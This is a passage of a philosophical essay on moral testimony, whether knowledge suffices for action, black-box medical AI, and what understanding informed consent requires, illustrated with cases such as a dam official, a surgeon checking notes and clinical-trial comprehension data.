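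The philosopher Laura Callahan holds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that genuine moral understanding involves emotional responses, which testimony can't easily pass on. Eleanor might learn her friend's whole argument, win debates with it, and feel nothing when she passes a lorry packed with pigs. Callahan would say that Eleanor still doesn't fully understand why eating meat is wrong. Philosophers called sentimentalists would add that she is missing evidence that it is wrong. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* explains that, on their view, an emotional experience can justify a moral belief, just as seeing a red ball justifies believing that the ball is there.

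Callahan thinks her account explains the oddity of moral deference better than accounts like Hills's. Slome (2021) disputes this in *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*. Feeling surely helps people notice moral reasons and care about them. But a judge who has heard hundreds of cruelty cases may feel very little at the next one, and it would be strange to say she no longer understands why cruelty is wrong. Callahan could reply that the judge still draws on what she once felt, which Eleanor can't do.

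### Moral deference as ordinary advice

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, thinks there is nothing especially wrong with relying on others for moral beliefs, because people do it whenever they take moral advice. In one of her examples, Tom and Sara are planning a wedding, and Sara's family has offered enough to cover less than half the cost. The couple know that Tom's wealthier parents would gladly pay more than Sara's, but they are unsure whether it would be fair to ask. They consult a friend, whose judgement they have good reason to trust over their own because they will have to pay for whatever their parents don't. Sliwa adds that some people are better at recognizing unfairness because they have had more practice, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays.

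Hills distinguishes taking advice, which a person weighs for herself, from taking testimony, which she simply believes. Sliwa replies that it may be wrong for Tom and Sara to weigh their friend's answer, because if they keep thinking, they may talk themselves into whatever saves them money.

Sliwa agrees that something is wrong in Eleanor's case, but attributes it to the question she asks. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, and another friend, equally reliable in general, might have told her the opposite. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by picking one of them. If Sliwa is right, Eleanor doesn't know that eating meat is wrong, so Hills's argument fails at its first step.

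In other cases, the trouble is that the person needs to ask at all. Sliwa imagines Sam, who sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. His ignorance is appalling, but since he is ignorant, phoning is the best thing he can do. Other people ask for bad reasons, such as a woman who consults her mother about every hard moral decision so that she can blame her if it goes wrong. Sliwa says this woman isn't really taking advice, because she is getting her mother to decide for her.

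These examples are convincing about when people may defer, but much of Hills's point still holds. Tom and Sara did nothing wrong by asking their friend. Yet if Tom's father asks why it is fair for him to pay twice as much as Sara's parents, they may have no answer. Sliwa can reply that the friend should have told them the reason, and she rightly insists that people often learn reasons this way. In a later paper, Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. By that definition too, one answer from a friend would give the couple very little moral understanding.

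### Whether telling is ever enough

The same dispute arises outside morality. Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, wrote that understanding "is not transmissible in the same sense as knowledge is". Someone who knows that the next train arrives at 4:15 can pass this on by saying it, but a teacher who explains how diabetes works can't count on her students to understand it as she does. Linda Zagzebski thinks this is because people have to see connections for themselves. In her view, a teacher can at most "recreate the conditions that produce understanding" (quoted in Malfatti 2021, *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*) and hope that the students come to understand. Hills thinks understanding is hard to pass on because it consists largely of abilities, and people rarely learn an ability such as swimming by listening to an explanation.

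Kenneth Boyd replies that nobody can believe something on another person's behalf either, yet beliefs pass easily from one person to another. In an example from Grimm, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic". His colleague immediately understands why he is late, because she already knows that traffic delays journeys. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd argues that testimony can give people moral understanding too, if they supply part of it from their own background.

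Hills could accept most of this. In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes two methods of teaching. "Transmission" gives the learner second-hand knowledge, and "propagation" gives her first-hand knowledge. So both sides agree that one person can help another to understand, and that the learner has to contribute something. They differ mainly over whether to call this help "passing on" understanding.

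The case is less clear when the learner contributes as much as she can and still doesn't see the connection. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm imagine a fire investigator who takes an apprentice to several burned buildings and explains how each fire started. The apprentice keeps asking why, and the investigator answers with chemistry and physics until she can only say, "Well, can't you see?" The apprentice believes every word but can't work out the cause of a complicated new fire. Ahlstrom-Vij and Grimm conclude that a person can take on all of an expert's beliefs without gaining the expert's grasp of how things depend on one another.

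Hu (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why*, denies this. He holds that nobody can know a cause without being able to answer a few what-if questions about it, so an expert who passes on her knowledge of a cause also passes on at least a rudimentary grasp of it. He adds that if the apprentice grasps less than the investigator, the apprentice can't share all the investigator's beliefs, because she has no exact idea of what the investigator grasps and so can't fully believe that it is accurate.

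This reply preserves the link between knowledge and understanding partly by making knowledge harder to pass on. On Hu's view, an apprentice who agrees with everything she is told may not believe some of it. Whether Hu is right makes little practical difference, since the apprentice still can't interpret the next fire scene.

Malfatti asks who deserves the credit when someone comes to understand something. Some philosophers compare understanding to a winning shot by Roger Federer, who alone gets the credit for it however good his coaches were. Malfatti compares it to Fabio Grosso's goal for Italy against Germany in the 2006 World Cup, which depended on a superb pass from Andrea Pirlo. She also distinguishes two ways of depending on other people. A passenger who hears from a stranger that her gate has changed, and then checks the screen, no longer needs the stranger's word. A theatregoer behind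 a pillar knows that Othello has just killed Desdemona only because a neighbour saw it and whispered the news. Malfatti argues that people depend on others for understanding in both ways. The official at the dam does, since she can check her formula herself but has to rely on others for tonight's forecast.

### When people defer

*Depth and deference* (Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, 2015) reports four online experiments with adults in the United States on how much people expect someone to be able to explain before they say that he understands. In the first, participants read about Richard, who has heard that general relativity explains some oddities in Mercury's orbit but can't answer any further questions about it. They agreed more strongly that he "knows why" the orbit has these oddities than that he "understands why". When Richard had never heard of the connection, participants agreed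 very little with either statement.

In the second experiment, 99 people rated the knowledge and understanding of a student called Edward at four stages as he learned why the dinosaurs died out. At first he had no idea that an asteroid was involved. Then he heard in a lecture that it was, but could say nothing more. Next he learned that debris had blocked the sunlight and stopped plants from growing. Finally he could explain the whole process, including why other asteroids had not caused extinctions. Both ratings rose at each stage, and from the lecture onwards the knowledge rating was higher. By the end both were near the top of the scale. Edward presumably learned most of this from teachers, so participants do not seem to have thought that people must reach understanding on their own.

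The other two experiments, with 65 and 47 participants, were about deference. Each participant read about eight people who accidentally lean on some keys and make an "X" appear on a computer screen. One knows almost nothing about computers, another has learned more about them than anyone else, and the rest fall in between. The table shows how closely ratings of knowledge and understanding followed participants' other judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match:

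| Judgement about the person | "Knows why" | "Understands why" |
|---|---|---|
| Good to ask how to make an X appear (third experiment) | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Good to ask about a technical problem with a computer (third) | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Could solve a problem with the computer (fourth) | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Good to ask how to solve that problem (fourth) | 0.62 | 0.72 |

Knowledge and understanding predicted equally well whom participants would ask about the X itself, but understanding better predicted whom they would ask about other computer problems. Wilkenfeld and colleagues suggest that people use the word "understands" to pick out experts, but they acknowledge that a correlation can't establish this. They also excluded about half of the people who started these two experiments, mostly for reasons common in online research, such as wrong answers to questions about the story. Still, the pattern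 makes sense, because someone who can only repeat an explanation can help with the question it answers, but a new problem requires someone who can do more.

### What an adviser can give an approver

An adviser can often supply a step that is missing from the dam official's reasoning. If she doesn't see why saturated ground is a reason to open the gates, he can tell her where the rain will go when the soil can't hold it. Anyone who has overwatered a pot plant can follow that. He needs to know what she already understands, because an explanation that works for an engineer may only give her another sentence to memorize.

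He can't do her reasoning for her. If she is like the apprentice, a longer explanation will only give her more to recite. She would probably gain more from an hour with the records of past storms, choosing a release for each and checking what it would have done to the lake and the village.

The adviser should also be careful with the word "best". The release protects the town from a flood at some risk to the farms' water in August, so calling it best involves a moral judgement about how to weigh the town's safety against the farms' supply. If the official accepts that judgement from him, she is in Eleanor's position, perhaps without noticing that she has taken someone's word on a moral question. The adviser can help by giving her the chances of a flood and of a shortage separately, and saying who would suffer from each. She can then rely on him for the figures and decide for herself what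 is fair.

Sometimes she should take advice about fairness too. If her brother farms below the dam, she has the same reason as Tom and Sara to trust someone with no stake in the answer. But if she consults a colleague only so that she can blame him later, he is making the decision and she is only agreeing to it. A good colleague would give her his reasons along with his answer. Then, if the storm misses and the fields dry out, she can give those reasons to a farmer who asks why the town's cellars mattered more than his crop.

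## The doctor who relies on a colleague's diagnosis: whether knowledge is enough to act on

An official who takes her figures from a trusted adviser may well know that they are right. Some philosophers think that knowledge is all she needs to act on them. Doctors make good test cases, since they often know something important only because a colleague or a laboratory has told them.

### The knowledge norm of action

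Hawthorne and Stanley observe in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that people often criticize an action by pointing out what the person didn't know. A doctor who uses a needle without knowing that it is safe seems negligent, even if he is confident and the needle turns out to be fine. In another of their examples, someone holds one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize, and a stranger offers her a cent for her ticket. She reasons that she should take the cent because her ticket will lose and a losing ticket is worth nothing. Her ticket is 99.99% likely to lose, but the reasoning is absurd because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley think her reasoning fails because she doesn't know that her ticket will lose.

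They propose a general rule, the knowledge norm of action. Let p be any statement:

*When a choice depends on p, a person may treat p as a reason for acting if and only if she knows that p.*

A choice depends on p when the best option if p is true differs from the best option if p is false. For example, whether to open a dam's gates depends on whether a storm is coming.

The rule is about which reasons a person may use, so she can do the right thing and still break it. Suppose an operation might kill a patient but is worth the risk. A surgeon who operates because "the patient will not die" makes the right choice for a bad reason. She could instead have reasoned that the operation gives him his best chance, which she does know. Similarly, a driver at a fork in the road may turn left because three of the five people she asked said the restaurant was that way. So the rule allows people to act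 under uncertainty. But it would count against an official who signs because "the storm will come" when she knows only that it probably will, and who therefore never thinks about the farms that will need the water if the storm misses.

Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, rejects both halves of the rule. Her counterexample to the claim that people may rely only on what they know is a woman who looks up a train online and plans her lunch around the 12.20 express. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. The woman doesn't know there is a 12.20, for much the same reason that Smith didn't know about the coins, yet it seems fine for her to rely on the train running.

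Hawthorne and Stanley would say that she has broken the rule but has a good excuse. That explanation is harder to apply to another of Brown's characters, a man who finds "potatoes" on a shopping list at home and comes back from the shop with only beer. The family really has run out of potatoes, but he didn't know this, because his children wrote the list as a joke. It would still be ridiculous for him to defend himself by saying he didn't know. If he was not entitled to use the premise that they were out of potatoes, it is hard to see why we blame him for ignoring it.

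Gao (2017), in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)*, adds that scientists may properly act on a theory they believe to be false, if it is close enough to the truth for their purpose. This objection is weaker, because a safety officer who uses the ideal gas law can give as her reason that the law is accurate enough for this flask, and she can know that.

### The surgeon who checks the notes

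The other half of the rule, that knowledge is always enough, matters more to someone who approves actions, because it would let her stop checking once she knew. Brown tests it with the example of a student shadowing a surgeon. In the morning, the surgeon examines a patient and decides to remove his diseased left kidney. In the afternoon, with the patient under anaesthetic, she stops to read his notes. The student asks whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she knows, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given what it would mean to take out the wrong one.

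Some invented numbers show why the nurse is right. Suppose surgeons in this position have the wrong side in mind once in 1,000 times. Removing the healthy kidney counts as a loss of 10,000, and looking at the notes costs 1. If the notes always reveal a mistake, then:

expected loss without checking = 1/1,000 × 10,000 = 10

expected loss with checking = 1

Checking saves an average of 9 per operation. Over 1,000 operations, a surgeon who always checks spends 1,000 on reading notes, while one who never checks can expect to lose 10,000 on a single patient.

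| Chance of error | Expected loss without checking | Expected loss with checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 | Check |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 | Check |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 | Operate |
| None | 0 | 1 | Operate |

Most people would agree with the nurse that the surgeon knows which kidney it is. Yet the surgeon is ten times as likely to be wrong as the lottery player, who doesn't know that her ticket will lose. So someone who knows something can be more likely to be wrong than someone who doesn't, while whether a check is worth making seems to depend on the chance of error, the harm an error would do, and the effort of checking.

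Hawthorne and Stanley would object to the calculation. On their view, whatever a person knows has a probability of 1 for her, so if the surgeon knows, there is no chance of error to multiply by 10,000. They hold this view because they want a person to be able to know whatever she correctly deduces from several things she knows. If she could know something that had a probability of only 0.999, she might know each of 1,000 independent facts and deduce that all of them are true, although the chance that they all are would be only about 37%. But if the surgeon's chance of error is zero, she is in the last row of the table, and reading the notes is a waste of time. Defenders of the rule therefore have to explain why it seems so obvious that she should read them.

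Those who think knowledge is enough to act on can reply that the surgeon doesn't know after all, because knowing takes more when more is at stake. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath hold that anyone who knows something may properly stop inquiring into it, so a surgeon who should still inquire doesn't know. But then she knew in the clinic which kidney it was, no longer knew by the time she reached the operating theatre, and might know again if the operation were cancelled, all with the same evidence. The reply also fails when the stakes are small and the odds are lopsided. Brown imagines offering Liz, who knows that she was born in England, a bet that pays a million millionths of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she wasn't. Liz would be silly to take it, but she presumably still knows where she was born when only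 £3 is at stake. Hawthorne and Stanley admit that someone who relied on this reply alone would have to tell her to accept the bet.

Another reply is that the surgeon knows but may not know that she knows. *Assertion, Practical Reasoning, and Epistemic Separabilism* likewise distinguishes between whether a person has followed the norm and how well she can tell that she has. Hawthorne and Stanley compare a man who knows that he turned off the coffee pot but feels anxious about it after leaving the house. They think he shouldn't go back, though they would excuse him if he did. The comparison isn't much help, because going home is far more trouble for him than glancing at the notes is for the surgeon. Brown adds that people are most likely to know without knowing that they know in borderline cases, and a surgeon who has examined the patient and seen his test results is not a borderline case.

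Hawthorne and Stanley's best reply is that a surgeon who operates without checking may reason correctly today but show a habit that will lead to disaster on a day when she only seems to know. Brown answers that if such days could easily happen, the surgeon probably doesn't know today either, and if they are rare, her habit is no worse than crossing a road that looks clear. But there seem to be cases in between. An error rate of one in 1,000 may be low enough for knowledge, but over 3,000 operations the surgeon would remove about three healthy kidneys, which is far too many when she could avoid the errors by reading a page.

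The reply therefore still works, but it gives up most of what an approver might have wanted from the rule. She wants to know whether to check before signing, and she should check whether or not she has knowledge. *Two Ways to Put Knowledge First* openly makes a similar separation, and advises defenders to keep the norm about reasons but drop the further claim that what people know determines what it is rational for them to do.

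### The oncologist with a one-line diagnosis

Lackey (2010), in *Acting on Knowledge*, also argues that someone can clearly know a thing and still be badly placed to act on it. Bird and Hills (2024) quote her most discussed example in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*. Matilda has been an oncologist for fifteen years. Her patient Derek has severe abdominal pain, and his scans come back on her day off. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and has time to tell Matilda only that Derek has pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek the diagnosis, which is correct.

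Matilda has what Lackey calls isolated second-hand knowledge. It is second-hand because it comes entirely from Nancy's word, and isolated because Matilda knows nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. Lackey thinks Matilda knows that Derek has cancer, but that this knowledge is not enough for her to tell him so. As his oncologist, she ought to be able to explain or justify the diagnosis, at least in part.

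Bird and Hills disagree with Lackey. They describe a haematologist whose laboratory sends her only the result when a blood test is straightforward, because she would reach the same conclusion from the data every time. They think she can clearly tell her patient that he is anaemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, gave the public a great deal of information that other people had analysed, and nobody complained. Bird and Hills also think that Lackey's view has an absurd consequence. On that view, Matilda could tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer, and that whatever anyone knows is true, but she could not tell him that he has cancer.

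They suggest that if Derek feels cheated, it may be because he expected this specialist to do the work herself. A couple who hired a celebrity chef for their wedding and got his sous-chef might feel cheated for the same reason. They don't share Lackey's reaction, and wonder whether this is because they are used to a national health service, where patients rely on the system more than on any one doctor.

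Bird and Hills are probably right that Matilda may pass on the diagnosis. But Derek will next ask whether the cancer has spread and whether anyone can operate, and she doesn't know. One of Bird and Hills's characters, a haematologist who tells her partner about a blood disorder, thinks it important that whoever breaks such news can answer questions about treatment.

The surgeon needs more certainty, but Matilda lacks something that more certainty wouldn't give her. If three senior oncologists confirmed Nancy's diagnosis, again without details, Matilda would be practically certain of it but still couldn't answer Derek. The surgeon could explain in detail why a diseased kidney has to come out, but that wouldn't help her if she had misremembered which side it was on.

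Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, say that Matilda needs understanding. They point out that most philosophers who ask when people may assert something assume it takes a certain amount of support, whereas Matilda needs support of a different kind. She doesn't understand why the diagnosis is right, such as which features of the scan point to a tumour and not to an inflamed pancreas. She could treat Derek perfectly well without knowing why he developed cancer, which possibly nobody knows.

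Perhaps Matilda needs only to be able to answer Derek's questions. Nancy could write out answers to the ten most likely ones, but a receptionist could read those to Derek just as well. If he asked whether an old illness might have affected the scan, the receptionist could not answer, while Matilda could probably work out an answer after seeing the images. The good mechanic also stood out by being able to answer questions nobody had prepared for, so this ability is hard to tell apart from understanding here.

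How much Matilda needs to understand depends on what she is about to do. Knowing that Derek has cancer is enough for her to get him an urgent appointment with a surgeon, but not to choose between an operation and chemotherapy, since that depends on how far the cancer has spread. Bird and Hills leave open whether people need more than knowledge for moral claims, such as the one about eating meat that Eleanor accepted from her friend.

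### Treatments nobody can fully explain

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although nobody can fully explain why it works. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues from treatments like this that doctors can be right to act without an explanation. His argument is roughly:

1. Doctors' theories about how diseases and treatments work are often incomplete or wrong.
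2. Careful tests can show that a treatment helps, even if nobody knows how.
3. Where knowledge of causes is this shaky, good test results are a better guide than a plausible explanation.
4. So doctors may rely on a treatment, or on a diagnostic program, that nobody can explain, as long as tests have shown that it works.

The history of heart medicine supports the third step. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors who had them were more likely to die suddenly. This reasoning made sense, but a large trial found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that clinicians routinely overestimate how well they predict and diagnose, and undervalue statistical methods that often do better.

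Lithium is a strong case against insisting on a mechanism, but a psychiatrist who prescribes it still has some understanding of it. She knows that a slightly higher dose can poison a patient and that dehydration raises the level of lithium in the blood. She can answer many what-if questions, just as the cook can without knowing the chemistry of onions. A doctor whose program reports only "cancer, 94%" may be unable to answer any such questions.

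*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* raises the practical objection that a program's benefits depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. A more accurate program can therefore do less good. Suppose doctors on their own are right 80% of the time, and a program that nobody can interpret is right 95% of the time. If doctors follow that program in only 70% of cases, chosen more or less at random, they will be right 90.5% of the time. If a program they can interpret is right only 92% of the time but they follow it in 95% of cases, they will be right 91.4% of the time. London could fairly answer that doctors should learn to follow the more accurate program, but until they do, a hospital may save more patients with the interpretable one.

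### Reliable methods that nobody can follow

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a case like London's for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that researchers may believe a program's results if the program is a reliable process, whether or not they can see how it works. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended this view to AI systems that yield, "most of the time, trustworthy results" (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, 2026). People already treat instruments this way, and a biologist can trust a microscope without knowing much optics.

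Doboszewski and Elder defend this approach for astronomy. Astronomers produce images of black holes by combining data from radio telescopes around the world, and they collect data faster than they can analyse it. They published an image from their 2018 observations only in 2024. Machine learning could speed up the analysis, but Doboszewski and Elder would trust it only where other methods can independently check the results. Where such checks exist, they see little need for the programs to be explainable. Waiting for a full explanation might also be futile. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that some obstacles to understanding how neural networks learn come from features that nobody could remove without fundamentally changing how the networks learn.

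Computational reliabilism is a view about what to believe, and the surgeon's case shows that having good grounds for a belief doesn't settle whether to act on it. Being right "most of the time" may be enough for a researcher who can correct a mistake next month, but even 999 times in 1,000 is not enough for a surgeon about to remove a kidney if checking is easy.

A good record may also be weaker evidence than it seems. A drug company can test a treatment on thousands of patients, but few great storms reach a dam. Suppose the forecasting system has been right about all 60 so far. A system with a 5% error rate would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing that, so the official can't confidently rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, she would need an unbroken record of about 30,000 storms. If a mistake would be 10,000 times as bad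 as the trouble of checking, she should check. She can phone the river station or, if she grasps how the lake's level depends on the flows, spend a minute with the formula, which is enough to catch a serious typing error however good the system's record is.

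## The patient who signs for surgery: authorizing and merely going along

A surgeon may not operate until the patient agrees, however carefully she has checked which kidney to remove. He probably knows far less about kidneys than she does, but the decision is his. Since the 1970s, medical ethicists have argued about what his agreement has to involve and how much he must understand for it to count.

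### Submitting and authorizing

Faden and Beauchamp (1986) give the fullest account in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*. In the chapter *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, they describe John, who agrees to a treatment plan only because his doctor has ordered it. They compare him to a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal. The child goes along, but nobody would say he gave permission.

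Many Americans seem to have viewed consent much as John does. When a national survey asked what "informed consent" meant, one of the most common answers was that patients let the doctor do whatever is necessary or best, and 21% said they had no understanding of the term. Health professionals sometimes said "consenting the patient" to mean getting a signature.

On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a patient gives informed consent in the full sense when she:

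1. has substantial understanding;
2. is substantially free of control by others;
3. acts intentionally;
4. authorizes a professional to go ahead with a treatment or a study.

The first three conditions make an act autonomous. A patient who refuses an operation can meet them too, and Faden and Beauchamp call her decision an informed refusal. John fails the fourth condition, which is authorization. A person who authorizes something uses their own right or power over it to give someone else the right to act, and takes on some responsibility for the result. John never uses any authority of his own, because he treats all of it as the doctor's.

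Patients can meet these conditions because Faden and Beauchamp require only "substantial" understanding, not complete understanding. They reject the view that nobody ever gives genuine consent. They also think it makes no difference who first suggested the operation, or whether doctor and patient reached the decision together. A patient can accept the surgeon's plan unchanged and still authorize it. This matters for approvers in general, since most of them are judging somebody else's proposal.

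### What she has to understand

Faden and Beauchamp require the patient to understand both that she is authorizing something and what she is authorizing. Suppose Anna is about to have her gall bladder removed. She has read about the operation, can list its risks and has no objection to it. But she thinks that the surgeon made the decision last week and that the form only confirms that somebody has talked to her. Anna understands the operation, but she hasn't authorized it, because she doesn't know that the decision is hers.

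According to Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Anna would have to know the nature of the operation, its purpose, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives in order to understand what she is authorizing. She could have learned this anywhere, and if she were a surgeon she might need no explanation. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, read Faden and Beauchamp as requiring a patient to understand every truth she would consider relevant to her decision. If Anna sings for a living, for instance, she would need to know that the breathing tube used during surgery occasionally injures the vocal cords, a risk that another patient might not care about.

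### Signatures that count only in law

Courts and hospitals can't see into a patient's mind, so their rules mostly cover things people can check, such as what the doctor said and whether the patient signed. Faden and Beauchamp call consent that satisfies these rules "effective", and they show that effective consent and real authorization can each occur without the other.

In one example, Carol, who is nineteen, gives a kidney to her identical twin after a car accident. She has thought about donating for years, and she discusses it in detail with the transplant team. But people under twenty-one cannot consent to surgery in her state, and her parents, who were in Nepal at the time, sue the hospital. Carol therefore authorized the operation without giving legally effective consent.

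Under a North Carolina statute, a signed form could count as valid consent even if the patient had not understood it, as long as a reasonable person would have understood it. It could also count if nobody had told the patient anything, as long as a reasonable person who had been told would have agreed.

Faden and Beauchamp accept that rules must take account of cost and of what courts can prove. But they think that, other things being equal, rules are better if they lead to more real authorizations, turn away fewer people like Carol, and accept fewer signatures from people who authorized nothing.

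### What people in trials understand

Requiring substantial understanding has an awkward consequence, because many people who take part in medical research don't have it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants, some of them parents who had agreed on a child's behalf. The table gives the share who understood each point:

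| Point | Understood by |
|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% |
| Potential benefits | 74.0% |
| Purpose of the study | 69.6% |
| Potential risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% |
| Placebo (some people get a dummy treatment) | 53.3% |
| Randomization (chance decides who gets which treatment) | 52.1% |

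Only 54.9% of participants could name at least one risk. The reviewers found no improvement over thirty years. Some participants may have understood at the time and then forgotten, since one team interviewed people about five years after the trial.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, updated the analysis and found that 67.3% of participants understood that taking part was voluntary, 39.4% understood randomization, and 4.8% understood placebo. The earlier figure for placebo was 53.3%, and a drop that large probably reflects a change in the studies or questions more than a decline in understanding.

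These figures come from research, not ordinary surgery. In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski thinks conclusions from trials may be extended to medical consent in general, with some reservations. The review examined what patients understood, which can differ from what they say they understood.

The mistakes are often about things that matter. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in which 29% wrongly agreed that researchers had already proven the treatment in their trial to be the best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Ethicists call this kind of error the therapeutic misconception. A person who makes it mistakes research, which aims at general knowledge, for care meant to benefit her.

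Experts waver when they see such results. Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt had a panel of experts agree on the facts that people must understand before giving samples to a biobank, a store of human tissue for research. They then told the panel that a third of potential participants hadn't understood all of these facts, even after going over them again. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the experts were unwilling to turn away people who hadn't understood them.

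### How little might be enough

One response is that the standard was too high. Gopal Sreenivasan argued this in the *Lancet* in 2003. A later version, Sreenivasan (2007), in *Does Informed Consent to Research Require Comprehension?*, accuses the usual view of confusing an ethical aspiration with a minimum standard, and of making researchers wholly responsible for whether participants understand. Worse, it would force many perfectly ethical studies to stop. Bromwich (2014), in *Understanding, interests and informed consent*, sets out the 2003 argument, which goes roughly like this:

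1. Many participants will not adequately understand a trial, so insisting that they do would endanger a lot of valuable research.
2. A rule that costs so much needs a strong justification. The obvious one is that people who understand a trial can protect their own interests.
3. Some trials are good for the participants themselves, even leaving aside what science gains, and an independent committee has confirmed this. The interests of people in these trials are already safe.
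4. So a competent adult who volunteers for such a trial, after receiving the relevant information, gives valid consent even if she is wrong about its risks and benefits.

Sreenivasan still requires her to know what it means to consent and to have a basic idea of what will happen to her, for example that she will have injections.

Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit the third step. Even a trial that compares two standard drugs usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies, which carry some risk and don't benefit the participant. In the few studies that add nothing, participants are right to think that the care is meant to help them, so they have no misconception to excuse. The fourth step also doesn't follow from the third. A committee's approval may mean that the participant's ignorance won't hurt her, but that doesn't show that she authorized anything, because people can also come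 to no harm from decisions that others make for them.

Sreenivasan also suggests that, in a trial of this kind, consent given without understanding should be treated the same as refusal without understanding. Bromwich disagrees because consent permits others to do things to a person's body that would otherwise violate her rights, while refusal leaves her as she was. Medical practice also treats the two differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes a patient who refuses safe, urgent surgery because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. Even if there is no time to correct him, doctors may not restrain him and operate.

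The official at the dam can't rely on this asymmetry. She needs to understand as much to refuse a release as to approve one, because the town may flood if she refuses after misunderstanding the forecast.

Millum and Bromwich also require very little understanding, but they argue from what it takes to consent at all, not from the trial being good for anyone. If a patient mishears a doctor's request to draw his blood as a question about bad traffic and says yes, he hasn't consented to the blood draw. They conclude that a person must understand that she is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to allow. She doesn't need to understand the risks or the purpose, just as someone can lend a friend her car for an hour without knowing why he needs it.

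The main example is a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. In one version, the researcher knows only about A and B. In the other, she also knows about C but doesn't disclose it. In both, she tells the participant about A and B and says there may be unknown risks. His consent seems valid in the first version and invalid in the second, although he understands the same things in both. So the second consent must be invalid because the researcher withheld C, not because the participant didn't know about it.

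That reasoning is convincing about risk C, but in both versions the participant understands something about risk. He knows of two dangers and that there may be more. The example therefore doesn't show that someone who thought the drug was harmless could validly agree to take it.

Dougherty has a case that bears on this directly. Mortar fire has trapped a refugee under rubble, and a medic who doesn't speak the refugee's language has three options:

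- move the refugee now, with a 50% risk of paralysis;
- wait for engineers who could do it safely, with a 10% risk that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee;
- prop up the shelter with a beam, which would crush the refugee's foot.

The medic can explain only the first option, using gestures, and can't convey the risk. The refugee gives a thumbs-up. The refugee knows what the medic proposes to do, and the medic has hidden nothing. Yet Dougherty thinks the thumbs-up doesn't justify the move, and that the medic must instead do whatever is best for the refugee.

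Millum and Bromwich could reply by treating the refugee as they treat Billy, who has epilepsy and agrees to let surgeons implant a device in his brain. Billy stares out of the window, barely skims the form and asks nothing. They agree that enrolling him may be wrong even if his consent is valid, because researchers also have a duty to help people decide well, and this duty is stronger when more is at stake. But Dougherty's description of the refugee's case seems better, since it is hard to believe that someone who thought they were agreeing to a lift out of the rubble had accepted an even chance of paralysis.

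Millum and Bromwich hope that most consent to research will count as valid under their lower standard, and suggest that the number of invalid consents "may be quite small". The survey data cast some doubt on this. About a quarter of participants didn't know that taking part was voluntary, and about a quarter didn't know they were in a study. If they were just as confused when they signed, many of them didn't even understand that they could refuse, or what they were agreeing to.

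### "Do what you think best"

Some patients don't want to understand their surgery. Anna may find the details upsetting and tell her surgeon, "Do what you think best." Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient can autonomously hand over all her medical decisions in this way. She then gives informed consent to letting the surgeon decide.

Another patient might say the same words because he thinks doctors always decide such things. Like John, he only goes along. Anna authorizes something, because she knows that the decision is hers and chooses to give it to the surgeon. She has approved the surgeon's making the choice, but she hasn't approved the removal of her gall bladder in the sense of deciding on that operation for her own reasons.

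Such an authorization has limits, though Anna may never have spelled them out. Dougherty imagines that Taylor asks Cameron for permission to surprise them, and Cameron agrees. If the surprise turns out to be a punch, Cameron can fairly complain that this wasn't what they had in mind. Likewise, Anna can object if her surgeon removes her appendix because he decides she would be better off without it, though she can hardly object if he finds another stone in her bile duct and removes that.

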